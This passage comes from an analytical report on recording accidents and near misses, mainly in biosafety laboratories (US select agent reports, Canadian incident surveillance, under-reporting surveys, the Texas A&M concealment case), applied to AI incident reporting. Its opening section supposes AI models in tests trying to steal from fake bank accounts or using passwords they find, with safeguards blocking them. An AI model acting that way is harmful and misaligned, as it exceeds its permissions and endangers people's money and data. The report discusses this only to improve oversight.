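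### Tests, real systems and safeguards

Suppose a developer builds an imitation company inside a sealed computer, with invented staff and fake bank accounts, and a model tries to steal from it. No real money could have been lost. In Wei and Heim's scheme, the developer has discovered a hazard, which is the purpose of such tests. Calling it a near miss would also penalize careful developers, since those who tested most would report the most near misses. The result should still be recorded, but as a finding about the model.

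Suppose that someone has set up the test wrongly, and the bank is real. The model may behave in the same way, because all the information it has still suggests that the company is imaginary. If it never uses the connection, the mistake has created a situation. If it tries to move real money and fails, that is a near miss, and if it succeeds, that is a harm event. Even a break-in that damages nothing may be a harm event if it violates the owner's rights. The Boston University tularemia infections are a close parallel in laboratories. The workers thought they had a harmless strain, and if they had been right, the same work would have made nobody ill.

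This comparison shows that a near miss depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model itself. A record of only the model's behaviour would omit the wrong connection, which is easier to fix than the behaviour.

Actions that a safeguard stops are harder to classify. Wei and Heim's example of a near miss is a political deepfake that a user makes with an AI system but that social media platforms remove before it spreads. In this case, the safeguard belongs to other companies. If the AI system's own filter had refused to make the deepfake, the system would seem to have worked. But if that meant there was no near miss to report, a developer could describe almost any safeguard as part of its system and report nothing.

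A better test is what would have happened if the safeguard had failed. If several other safeguards remained, the blocked action is a routine event, like a splash on a laboratory visor. If the payroll system's refusal was the last safeguard keeping the agent from everyone's salaries, it was a near miss, even though the system was designed to refuse. This test requires judgment, because safeguards that look separate may fail together. For example, two filters built on the same model may both miss the same trick. The developer also has an incentive to assume that the next safeguard would have worked.

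### One fault in thousands of runs

When a technician pricks her thumb, the laboratory has one incident to count. But thousands of copies of an AI model can run at the same time, and if the model tends to try passwords it comes across, many copies may do so in a single afternoon. It is unclear whether the company should count that as one near miss or thousands.

The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows several events to share one entry. Perset and Aranda included it because small incidents can add up to a serious one, but they give no rule for when events belong to the same series. The Wikipedia editors have no consistent rule either. They give one row to the 74 or more anthrax shipments from Dugway, and one to at least 13 escapes of foot-and-mouth virus from various European laboratories over 33 years. A single row makes sense for the anthrax shipments because they came from one place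 and one recurring failure. The European escapes probably had several causes, and a reader can't learn much about any particular escape from one row.

Counting every run could let one widespread fault outnumber everything else in the record, and it would make the most popular model look the most dangerous because people used it most. But a single entry with no numbers would make a fault that appeared twice look the same as one that appeared 3,000 times.

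The sensible compromise is to count one incident for each cause and record how many runs were affected and how many there were in total. Suppose one developer finds the password fault in 3,000 of 2 million runs, and another finds it in 30 of 10,000. The first has a hundred times as many cases but half the rate, 0.15 percent against 0.3 percent. Each would have one incident on the record, and readers could compare the rates.

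Grouping events by cause works only if somebody knows the cause. Two agents may both try passwords they find, one because of its training and the other because of a badly worded instruction. Until engineers have investigated, grouping the two is a guess, and companies that want a short record will tend to guess that events share a cause. Each entry should therefore include the reason for grouping its events, so that others can split it later.

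### Three hundred to one

People who argue for recording near misses often say that near misses far outnumber harmful accidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. The number 300 is usually traced to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury.

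Even on Heinrich's figures, there are 300 harmless accidents for every harmful one only if minor injuries don't count as harm. If they do, the ratio is 300 to 30, or ten to one.

The figures are doubtful. Fred Manuele, an American safety specialist, compared the editions of Heinrich's book and found that the explanation of the ratio changed from one to the next. Nobody has been able to check the original records. The 300 is the least certain of the three numbers, since an insurer hears mainly about accidents that cost money.

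Manuele's other criticism matters more for prevention. Many managers took the ratio to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion, but serious accidents often have different causes. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that fewer near misses can mean fewer harm events, which is believable where both have the same cause, as with needlesticks. But preventing every needlestick at the Sverdlovsk anthrax plant would not have stopped the release of spores through its unfiltered vent.

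In a hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. That is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. The Wikipedia list has the opposite balance, with about four harmful events for every near miss. Hospitals and laboratories surely differ, but much of the gap must come from who records the incidents, since nurses can report mistakes that hurt nobody and newspapers rarely print them.

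For AI, the ratio would be close to meaningless. It would change enormously depending on whether a fault that appears in 3,000 runs counts once or 3,000 times, and on whether the count includes actions that safeguards stopped. Heinrich was also writing about factories where the work changed slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months and change the safeguards even more often, so a ratio measured on one model may not hold for the next.

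The case for recording near misses doesn't depend on Heinrich's ratio. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* bases it instead on policymakers' need to understand the extent and circumstances of near misses as well as accidents. A single blocked login can reveal a password that someone should have deleted. But a developer can't estimate hidden harm from the number of near misses. If it logged 600 near misses and no harm, Heinrich's figures would imply that it had overlooked two major accidents and 58 minor ones, when it might just have a very sensitive alarm.

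## What do mandatory laboratory systems record that the public list misses?

In 2024, U.S. laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents to the federal government, none of which caused a known illness. Canadian laboratories reported 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year. The Wikipedia list has no entry for 2024. Both countries require these reports by law, and most of the reported events are near misses.

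### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

The United States has regulated select agents through the Federal Select Agent Program since 2003. These agents include the microbes that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola, as well as foot-and-mouth virus and poisons such as ricin. CDC runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service because some select agents threaten animals or crops rather than people.

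Anyone who wants to keep, use or transfer a select agent must register. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations held a registration at the end of the year, and 8,902 people had permission to work with the agents after an FBI records check. The program carried out 196 inspections that year.

The duty to report accidents applies to more laboratories than the duty to register. Anyone who has a select agent, including a hospital laboratory that finds one by chance in a patient's blood, must notify the program immediately of any theft, loss or release. A theft is the unauthorised taking of material. A loss is a failure to account for material, and the laboratory must report it even if the material later turns up. A release is either an occupational exposure or an escape beyond the primary containment barriers, such as a safety cabinet. Laboratories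 report all three on Form 3 and must also contact law enforcement agencies where appropriate. The program notifies the FBI of every theft and loss.

The word "release" can mislead outsiders because it includes accidents in which the microbe never leaves the room, such as a technician pricking her finger with a contaminated needle. None of the 273 releases in 2024 spread infection among workers or beyond a laboratory.

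The program reviewed each report and agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the releases had posed little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 involved exposures. Laboratories decided that seven of these needed no medical follow-up. After the remaining 224, they provided 945 people with follow-up that ranged from watching for symptoms to antibiotics.

Registered laboratories, which work with select agents deliberately, sent 83 of the 273 reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, which also accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Many unregistered laboratories test patient samples, and several people may have worked near a sample before anyone learns that it contains *Brucella*.

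The paperwork helps to reveal these exposures. A laboratory that identifies a select agent in a sample must report the finding whether or not anything went wrong. The instructions for the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* require unregistered laboratories to report certain agents immediately and to send the form within seven calendar days. *APHIS/CDC Form 4A*, the version for diagnostic samples, requires the laboratory to state whether anyone handled the sample outside primary containment in a way that may have caused a release or exposure. If so, the laboratory must also file Form 3. Technicians therefore don't have to recognise an accident when it happens, because the laboratory must answer this question after it identifies the agent. Laboratories sent 1,484 of these identification reports in 2024.

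The program also received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. One laboratory recovered its missing material. The other eight losses were record-keeping problems, such as a failure to update the inventory after someone used or destroyed a sample.

### Sanctions, and why the public list has no row

The program can suspend or revoke the registration of a laboratory that breaks the rules. It can also refer the laboratory to federal investigators, who may seek civil penalties, and notify the FBI of possible crimes. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it made one referral, which concerned inventories and other records rather than a failure to report an accident. This might mean laboratories report reliably, or that the program seldom catches those that don't.

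Most of the 2024 events would not meet the public list's criteria. The program recorded no staff infections and no spread outside a laboratory, and the list's editors disagree about whether to include exposures that infect nobody. The eight record-keeping errors would not belong on the list at all.

An editor couldn't write a row for each of the 231 exposures, because the annual report doesn't give the place, date or pathogen for any individual release. It also doesn't give the number that involved needles, spills or animal bites. The editor could add one row for the whole year, but readers would learn little from it about how any of the accidents happened.

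### Later figures and a new form

In July 2026, the latest figures were still those in the 2024 annual report, released on 10 September 2025. For 2025, CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* had only a summary of how quickly the program issued its inspection reports.

The figures for 2025 may be hard to compare with those for 2024, because a revised list of select agents took effect on 16 January 2025. The health department had proposed removing three species of *Brucella* from the list (Federal Register, 2024). Laboratories reported finding those species 240 times in 2024. Without them, the number of reported releases would probably fall even if laboratories became no safer.

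The same notice had a section on the discovery of select agents. CDC returned to this problem on 8 September 2026, when it proposed a new Form 6 for select agents found in places not registered to hold them. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary of the proposal by the training company Learn Laws, reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some samples had belonged to scientists who had left, and others had labels with obsolete names. The forgotten smallpox vials found in 2014 are a well-known example.

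Laboratories have been reporting discoveries of forgotten samples on Form 3, which is designed for thefts, losses and releases. The proposed separate form would let the program study these discoveries separately. In Wei and Heim's terms, the program would then record situations as well as incidents. The public could comment on the proposal until 9 November 2026.

### Laboratory Incident Notification Canada

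Canada's system covers a much wider range of microbes. Canadian law sorts pathogens into four risk groups. Group 1 does not normally make healthy adults ill, and group 4 includes the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola. A laboratory that works with anything in group 2 or above needs a licence, with some exemptions, and must report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada "without delay". Breaking the law is an offence, and the government can suspend or revoke a licence.

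The reports go to a surveillance system called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, which started in December 2015. A laboratory fills in a standard online form, investigates, and then sends a follow-up report on the causes and the changes it has made. The agency checks the reports and rules out those that the law doesn't cover or in which nobody was actually exposed. It publishes an analysis every year.

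The system covers two main kinds of incident. An exposure incident involves contact with, or closeness to, a pathogen or toxin that may cause infection or poisoning. A non-exposure incident occurs when, for example, a laboratory loses a pathogen or discovers one it has no licence to hold.

*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 928 events that laboratories reported from 2016 to 2022. The agency ruled out 101 of them, leaving 361 exposure incidents, 355 non-exposure incidents and 111 other notifications, such as plans to alter a laboratory in a way that could affect containment.

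Laboratories at first listed 819 people as exposed in the 361 incidents, but the agency ruled out 38, leaving 781. Of these, 753 did not develop an infection, 25 had a suspected or confirmed one, and three developed antibodies, which the agency counted separately. Nobody reported a chronic illness. The laboratories rated 84 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor.

These figures give one suspected or confirmed infection for about every 31 people exposed. That ratio has a firmer basis than Heinrich's 300 to one, because the agency defined its terms and published its method. But the ratio depends on how many minor exposures laboratories report, and the true number of exposures per infection is probably higher, because a splash is easier to overlook than a sick worker.

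The figures for 2024 are similar. Tran and colleagues counted 185 reports, of which 71 were confirmed exposure incidents involving 132 people. Only one of the 71 led to a confirmed infection, with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium that many healthy people carry, and two more led to suspected infections. The other 68 were near misses of the kind that the public list rarely includes, and newspapers probably would not have reported even the infections.

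Half of the 71 reports arrived within five days of the incident. The slowest took 57 days, whereas one report in 2018 took 2,062 days, or more than five and a half years. Part of the improvement may be due to the data's cutoff date. The agency extracted the 2024 data on 10 January 2025, so they exclude any 2024 incident reported after that. The agency's total for 2023 has already risen from 63 incidents in its first report to 65.

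### What root causes add

For each exposure, Canadian laboratories must describe the immediate event and look for its root causes. If the event is a spill from a broken tube, the root causes might be a faulty centrifuge and a supervisor who never arranged an inspection.

In 2024 the laboratories cited 167 root causes for the 71 incidents. They cited human factors, such as a lapse of concentration or a decision to cut corners, in 62 percent of incidents. Missing, incorrect or ignored procedures came next at 38 percent, followed by equipment at 34 percent and training at 32 percent.

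These categories are too broad to show what a laboratory should change, so Tran and colleagues also read the written descriptions. They found that staff had often opened culture plates on an open bench without knowing that the plates held a higher-risk pathogen. Most had worn gloves and laboratory coats, but many had not protected their faces. Managers can respond by moving the work into a safety cabinet and buying face shields. Collecting similar accidents helps managers recognize a habit they can change, which they might mistake for bad luck if they saw only one such accident on a public list.

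The categories are less reliable for showing trends. Human factors rose from 13 percent of the root causes that laboratories cited in 2017 to 22 percent in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues point out that the agency added specific examples of human factors to its form in March 2018, which may have prompted laboratories to tick that box more often. The examples included managers who gave staff too little time to work safely, so the category does not always mean that the person at the bench was careless.

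Information on causes is also poorest for the most serious cases. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,058 people whom laboratories reported as exposed from 2016 to 2024. Thirty-six of them had suspected or confirmed infections or developed antibodies. The laboratories didn't know how the pathogen had reached 11 of these 36 (31 percent), compared with 10 percent of the people who stayed well. Some may have felt ill only long after the accident, when nobody could remember the details, or nobody may have noticed an accident at all.

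### What a denominator makes possible

Canada knows how many licences are active, so it can calculate an incident rate. Exposure incidents rose 65 percent, from 43 in 2016 to 71 in 2024, but the number of licences also grew, from 835 to 1,052. The rate therefore rose by only 31 percent, from 51.5 to 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences.

The rate also allows 2024 to be compared with earlier years. The average for 2016 to 2023 was 55.5 per 1,000, but the yearly rates ranged from 38.2 to 95.4. The difference between 2024 and the earlier average was not statistically significant. Tran and colleagues suggest that laboratories' return to normal work after the pandemic may explain part of the recent rise. They also mention the agency's webinars, courses and inspections, which may have taught more laboratories to report, in which case part of the increase would reflect better reporting.

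No such rate can be calculated for the Wikipedia list, because nobody knows how many laboratories worldwide its editors would need to count. In the United States, a rate can be calculated only for registered laboratories, since there is no published denominator for the 190 reports from unregistered ones. Registered laboratories made 83 reports under 230 registrations, or 361 per 1,000. That is about five times the Canadian rate, but it doesn't show that American laboratories are more dangerous, because American registrations are only for select agents and about half of the 83 releases seem to have exposed nobody.

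### Why does Canadian industry report so few exposures?

Even a good denominator can leave the most important question open. The differences between Canadian sectors in 2024 are very large.

| Sector | Licences | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 11.5 | 24 |
| Academic | 221 | 24 | 108.6 | 19 |
| Hospital | 166 | 26 | 156.6 | 63 |
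| Government public health | 42 | 11 | 261.9 | 22 |
| Government animal health | 17 | 3 | 176.5 | 3 |
| All others | 83 | 1 | 12.0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 | 132 |

The academic row lists fewer than 24 exposed people for 24 exposure incidents, although each incident should involve at least one person. The agency takes details of exposed people mainly from follow-up reports, and some universities may not have sent theirs. The public health rate is based on only 42 licences, so one more incident would raise it by about 24 per 1,000.

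Private companies held half of the licences but reported only six of the 71 incidents. At the academic rate, they would have reported 57. The gap was similar from 2016 to 2023, when the industry rate averaged 11.5 and the academic rate averaged 106.9.

Companies may simply work more safely. Their laboratories tend to repeat standard tests, whereas universities teach beginners and carry out more varied experiments. From 2016 to 2024, students made up 45 percent of the people exposed in academic laboratories, and 30 percent of the people exposed there were doing research on live animals, which can bite or make a needle slip. Data on protective equipment are weak evidence that companies work more safely. Equipment problems affected a much smaller share of the exposed people in industry than in academia, but the share was also low in public health laboratories, which had the highest incident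 rate of all.

Companies may also do hazardous work less often under each licence. A firm that opens its freezer twice a month counts as one licence, and so does a hospital laboratory that cultures bacteria all day. The agency doesn't collect the number of staff or the hours they work, so it can't calculate a rate per worker.

Companies may report fewer of their accidents, which is the explanation that should worry a regulator most. The six incidents they reported in 2024 involved an average of four people each, the highest figure of any sector. We would expect this if companies reported large accidents but not small ones. From 2016 to 2024, 35 percent of the people exposed in industry were in incidents of moderate severity, compared with 17 percent across all sectors. But "negligible" was still the most common rating in industry, so at least some companies report trivial events. Laboratories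 also choose these ratings themselves.

Infections offer a rough check on whether companies conceal minor exposures, because infections are harder to hide than splashes. If companies were concealing many minor exposures but few infections, the gap between academia and industry should be much smaller for infections than for exposures. From 2016 to 2024, industry reported four people who were infected or developed antibodies, and academia reported 13. Dividing these by the number of licences in 2024 gives about 8 per 1,000 licences for industry and 59 for academia. Academia's rate is more than seven times industry's, which is close to the ninefold gap in exposure incidents.

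This suggests that safer work or less work per licence explains most of the difference. But four cases are too few to be sure, and a company could also fail to report an infection or never connect it with the laboratory. Tran and colleagues conclude in their 2026 study that nobody can determine the extent of under-reporting, especially by sector. Every licence holder has the same legal duty to report, but it's impossible to tell from the reports alone which of them comply.

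### Canada's voluntary channel

Since November 2021, Canadian laboratories have also been able to report incidents that the law doesn't cover. These include incidents with group 1 microbes, incidents in places that don't need a licence, and exposures to raw samples, such as blood or milk, from which nobody has yet grown the pathogen.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* gives a total of 213 reports, some about events before 2021. Of these, 139 concerned exposures, although the agency ruled out 16. The exposure reports included one suspected and one confirmed infection. The other 74 reports concerned non-exposure incidents, including three thefts of biological agents. From 2016 to 2022, laboratories reported only one theft through the mandatory system, and the agency found that it had not happened.

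Many of the voluntary reports involve serious pathogens. Group 3 pathogens, which can cause severe or fatal disease, made up a larger share of the voluntary reports than of the mandatory ones, because hospital technicians often handle raw samples before anyone knows what is in them. If a sample turned out to contain a select agent, a technician in the United States would have to report the exposure, while in Canada reporting an exposure to the same sample could be voluntary. Whether a report is mandatory therefore has little to do with how much danger the technician was in.

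The voluntary channel shows that some laboratories will report incidents when the law doesn't require it. It doesn't show whether voluntary reporting works better or worse than mandatory reporting, because the two channels cover different events. Nobody knows how many incidents occurred that the law didn't require laboratories to report, so the 213 reported could be most of them or a small fraction. The laboratories that reported may also have been those already used to the agency's forms. A fair test would need similar laboratories to report the same kinds of accident, some under a legal duty and some by choice.

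### Reports to the National Institutes of Health

Outside the select agent rules, American oversight depends heavily on who pays for the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes the select agent program as the only federal biosafety oversight with enforceable legal penalties. The NIH has separate guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, which scientists have altered or built. They apply to institutions that receive NIH money for any research of this kind. An institution that ignores them may lose funding but does not break the law, so reporting under the guidelines is somewhere between voluntary and mandatory.

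The NIH guidelines cover some pathogens that are not select agents and some minor events that the select agent rules leave out. If a worker spills a select agent inside a safety cabinet, the laboratory doesn't have to report a release, because the cabinet has protected her. But the laboratory must still tell the NIH about the spill if the microbe is recombinant.

Klotz (2019), in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”*, compared these rules and thought the select agent rule was more reasonable. He used public records requests to obtain 123 reports to the NIH from 2004 to 2017, covering 128 incidents, all from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. He did not request the much more numerous reports from level 2.

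The reports, some of which run to several dozen pages, contain details that annual statistics lack. In one, a worker left a tap running in a high-containment laboratory. The water overwhelmed the system that decontaminates waste and came up through the drains in other containment rooms on the floor below, including one where scientists worked on the 1918 influenza virus. A high-water alarm didn't reach the right maintenance staff. A category such as "human error" would account for the running tap but leave out the problem with the alarm.

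Klotz classified 86 of the 128 incidents, or 67 percent, as human error. Many involved needles, and some laboratories had responded by switching to blunt plastic needles for moving liquids between containers. He acknowledged that reporting to the NIH had been sporadic, but argued that this would hardly affect the percentage, since missing reports would lower the counts of human errors and other incidents alike. That is true only if both kinds of incident are equally likely to go unreported. Workers may be more willing to report a broken machine than their own mistakes, so the true share of human error may be higher.

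Klotz also used the reports to describe 11 infections that laboratories had at first failed to detect or report. Human error caused three, and the cause of the other eight is unknown. In 2006, for example, routine blood tests found that three workers had high levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. None of them felt ill or remembered an accident. Their university did not investigate thoroughly, but maintained that they had not been infected in the laboratory. Klotz found it very unlikely that three people who studied the bacterium had all caught it somewhere else.

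### What the systems leave out

Official records can miss a type of accident that the reporting forms don't cover. Klotz cites an investigation by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, into cases where laboratories did not fully kill a pathogen before sending it to a less secure laboratory. The select agent program knew of 10 such incidents from 2003 to 2015, and the auditors found 11 more. One of the main reasons the program missed them was that its forms did not require laboratories to identify these failures.

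The duty to report immediately also did not lead to earlier reports of the anthrax shipments from Dugway. Military staff sent live samples to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years because they believed they had killed the bacteria, and the Pentagon discovered the mistake only in May 2015.

Even when the government knows about an accident, the public may learn very little. The select agent program keeps the names and locations of registered laboratories in a secure database and publishes totals. The Canadian agency publishes much more about causes but doesn't name laboratories either. It held written descriptions of 70 of the 71 exposures in 2024, but instead of printing them, it published a chart of their most common words, in which "plate" ranked first with 52 appearances.

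The NIH reports contain full accounts, and anyone can request them, but Klotz removed the laboratories' names from his published table because some had marked their reports as confidential. Readers can still recognise a few. One report matches the tularemia infections at Boston University, and the Q fever report is probably about Texas A&M. If so, it provides the description missing from that incident's row in the Wikipedia list.

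Some accidents also fall outside a system because of the microbe involved. Neither the bacterium that causes tuberculosis nor the ordinary virus that causes Covid is a select agent, so an infection like the one at Academia Sinica would not count as a release under the American select agent rules. The NIH guidelines would cover it only if the virus were recombinant and the laboratory belonged to an institution with the right kind of NIH funding. A company that pays for its own research on such microbes generally falls outside both systems.

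The rules also exclude some weakened strains of select agents. One of the select agent program's main claims is that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker since 2003. Malcolm Casadaban's death from plague in 2009 doesn't contradict this claim, because he had been working with a weakened strain that the rules did not cover. After his death, 92 of his colleagues and other contacts took preventive medicine.

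## Why do laboratory workers and institutions stay silent, and what makes them report?

Even when the law clearly covers an accident, the regulator usually learns about it only if somebody reports it. Workers may keep quiet to avoid blame, institutions to protect their funding or their permission to work, and governments to avoid embarrassment. Many small accidents also go unreported because the people involved don't think they matter.

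Two microbiologists died in July and December 2000 after catching *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, in the laboratory. Investigators then looked for similar cases and found 14 that nobody had reported, eight of them fatal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) argues in *Biological Laboratories* (2010) that earlier reports might have prevented the two deaths.

### Fear of blame, or too minor to report?

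For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who work with infectious agents at biosafety level 2, the level of most hospital and university laboratories. Twelve said that their organisation had a reporting system but that staff used it only for serious incidents. Two worked for managers who encouraged reports, and one worked for an organisation with no reporting system. The twelve gave several reasons for silence, including complicated paperwork and fear of being blamed, being thought clumsy or losing their jobs. Some also disliked the new rules that followed each report.

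One interviewee described a colleague who took HIV samples out of a liquid nitrogen tank without wearing safety goggles. The vials burst and drops got into the colleague's eyes. Prompt treatment can prevent an HIV infection, but the colleague was so afraid of a scolding that the interviewee had to argue hard for the colleague to report the accident. In another case, a centrifuge exploded. Senior staff had taught newcomers not to bother weighing the tubes to balance them, but whoever had used the machine last got the blame.

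These accounts show how fear of blame works. They can't show how common it is, because Vijayan, who works for a biorisk company in Singapore, recruited the interviewees from her own network and asked them directly whether reporting involved fear. She also interviewed five aviation workers, who all said that the law requires a "just culture" in their industry, in which employers treat honest mistakes as a chance to learn and discipline only wilful violations. But she asked the aviation workers different questions, so the interviews are weak evidence that laboratories are worse than airlines.

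*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) compared workers' memories with official records at a Brazilian institute that breeds animals for research. Of its 134 animal workers, 53 volunteered to fill in a questionnaire. They described 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019, but only 16 appeared in official records. The other 13, or 45 percent, had gone unreported, although Brazilian law requires reporting. The records included two of the four bites and none of the five scratches.

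Fourteen workers explained why they had not reported an accident. Eight said it was minor, two did not want to report it, two said there was no protocol for treating it, one mentioned bureaucracy, and one said such accidents happened all the time. Nobody mentioned blame, but the research team included staff from the department that should have received the reports, and workers might have found it easier to tell them that an accident was minor than to admit being afraid of their boss.

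The 45 percent figure is also imprecise. Even if the 29 accidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 62 percent, and they were not a random sample because volunteers reported them. Some of the accidents, such as crushed fingers and headbutts from horses, had little to do with microbes.

Larger surveys, mostly of hospital staff, also find that many people don't report incidents. In *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya*, 89 of 116 laboratory workers had experienced an incident, and 56 of those 89 had reported it. In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a survey of operating-room nurses in China, only 478 (31 percent) of the 1,551 nurses who had seen a near miss had formally reported one.

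About 5,800 junior doctors answered the *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting*. Forty-five percent said that reporting took too much time, 32 percent did not know which incidents to report, and only 6 percent expected punishment. Laboratory workers may be more fearful than Japanese doctors, but fear still may not explain most silence.

The remedy depends on why workers stay silent. Those who fear dismissal need protection, but a promise of immunity would make no difference to those who think a scratch is trivial. They need a short form and a clear rule that scratches must be reported.

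### Reports that never leave the building

Biosafety officers, who oversee laboratory safety, see both the workers' reports and what the institution does with them. For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim consulted members of ABSA International's board, then sent a questionnaire to the association's mailing list. Sixty officers completed it, 41 of whom were responsible for at least one biosafety level 3 laboratory.

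Forty-nine of the 60 officers agreed that workers understood why reporting mattered for their own safety. Forty-nine also agreed that workers had significant reasons not to report. Of these, 29 mentioned loss of funding, 25 job loss, 25 the difficulty of reporting and 24 social pressure. Nine officers thought both that legal penalties would make workers report and that fear of losing their jobs would stop them, which would leave workers at risk of punishment whether or not they reported.

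Recording near misses had much less legal backing than recording infections. Only two officers said the law required them to keep records of near misses, while 49 called it an internal policy or simply good practice. One officer estimated that staff at their institution reported far fewer than 5 percent of near misses, but perhaps more than 95 percent of those involving the most dangerous pathogens. These figures are a guess, but it is plausible that people report more when the danger is obvious and the rules are strict.

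Manheim estimated a response rate of about 9 percent. The officers who answered were mostly American, and they were describing workers' motives second-hand. Laboratories with lax policies are probably less likely to have an officer who answers surveys, so the results may be too favourable. The survey can't be used to estimate a national rate of silence, but it does support the interviews on one point. The officers also think workers' fears are real, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

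In the same survey, 63 percent of the officers said that reports did not usually leave the institution where the accident happened. Even among the 41 officers with a level 3 laboratory, only 14 sent reports to a national agency.

Nearly all the infections reported in the anonymous Belgian survey had never become public. The Brazilian workers had not told their employer about their accidents, but some of the Belgian workers may have told theirs, and those employers may not have told anyone outside the institution. A system that protects workers would help in Brazil, but it might not have made many more of the Belgian infections public.

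Older research also suggests that asking staff directly reveals more infections. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, compares nearly 4,000 infections recorded up to 1976 with the 309 that reviewers found for 2000 to 2021. The earlier researchers surveyed laboratory staff, while the later ones relied on published reports. Laboratories have probably also become safer, so the difference can't be used to measure how many infections went unreported.

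### Why institutions and governments stay quiet

An institution may have more to lose from a report than the worker does. GAO mentions lost funding and bad publicity as reasons not to publish a report of an infection. A laboratory that reports a violation of the select agent rules may also face a fine or lose its registration, and in 2010 the rules offered no immunity for reporting. Managers can pass this pressure on to staff. Ross and Harper describe senior decision-makers who create a culture of fear that keeps workers from reporting.

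American nuclear plants benefit from reporting their own problems. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and scores their safety from 1 to 5. Part of the score depends on how well a plant's reporting system works, and a bad score can raise the plant's insurance premiums. The institute treats a fall in reports from one year to the next as a possible problem rather than an improvement. The federal nuclear regulator also reduces penalties for plants that find and correct their own faults.

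According to GAO, workers at these plants raised about 400,000 concerns a year, and the plants forwarded 3,000 to 4,000 of them to the institute. The system still failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where by 2002 corrosion had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's head. Laboratories may also be harder to organise this way. A nuclear accident at one company threatens the whole industry, so companies have a reason to police each other, but an infection at one university rarely threatens other universities.

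Governments have their own reasons for silence. Ross and Harper mention geopolitical consequences, intrusive scrutiny and damage to a country's reputation, and add that no country wants to appear on a list of places where laboratory leaks start outbreaks. Most countries don't require laboratories to document or report accidents. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) asks whether the world needs a common reporting standard, and whether anyone should enforce or verify it. Without verification, a government that wants to hide an accident could sign the standard and still not report it.

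| Who stays silent | Main motives | Remedies that could help | Remedies that would help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Blame, job loss, paperwork, a belief that the accident was trivial | Protection from discipline, short forms, news of what changed after a report | Larger fines for the institution |
| Institution | Lost funding, suspension, bad publicity | Inspections, penalties for concealment, lower penalties for prompt reports | Confidentiality for individual workers |
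| Government | Embarrassment, foreign scrutiny | Independent investigators, journalists, public incident lists, international verification | Domestic fines and immunity, which the government itself controls |

### Texas A&M

The Wikipedia list includes two infections in Texas without describing them. Both are part of the best-known case of an institution staying silent. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* after cleaning a chamber that the laboratory used to expose mice to airborne bacteria. She was ill for weeks before doctors diagnosed brucellosis in April. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the law required the university to notify CDC immediately, but it did not. It also did not report three workers with antibodies to the Q fever bacterium, another select agent.

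The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, used the Texas public records law to request documents about infections. The university reported the *Brucella* case to CDC in April 2007, a year late and only after the group had started asking. In June the group made the Q fever cases public. At the end of that month CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents, and inspectors who visited in July found further violations. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a fine of $1 million, the program's largest at the time.

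CDC had enough power to punish the university, but it had no reliable way to find out about infections. Its own inspections had not uncovered either set, and without the Sunshine Project it might never have learned of them.

A penalty deters concealment only if the institution thinks it might be caught. Suppose a university thinks that reporting an infection promptly would cost it $100,000 in delays and bad publicity. A $1 million fine for concealment would deter it only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in ten. A suspension of all its select agent research may hurt more than the fine, in which case a lower chance of discovery would be enough.

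Outside scrutiny made discovery more likely in this case because Texas A&M is a public university and has to answer public records requests. Private companies, whether they run laboratories or train AI models, usually don't. Managers who expect outsiders to read their documents may also write less down.

Other laboratories seem to have reported more afterwards. By 2010 the select agent program was receiving about 130 incident reports a year, and CDC attributed the increase to better awareness and compliance rather than to more accidents. The fine may have contributed, but the program had also published guidance in early 2008 with detailed examples of what to report, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from fear of being fined.

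### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

American aviation has a reporting system designed for people who have made a mistake. It began after an airliner crashed near Berryville, Virginia, in 1974. Investigators found that earlier crews had run into similar trouble in the area, partly because of inadequate maps and confusion over air traffic controllers' terms. Sharing those crews' reports across the industry might have prevented the crash.

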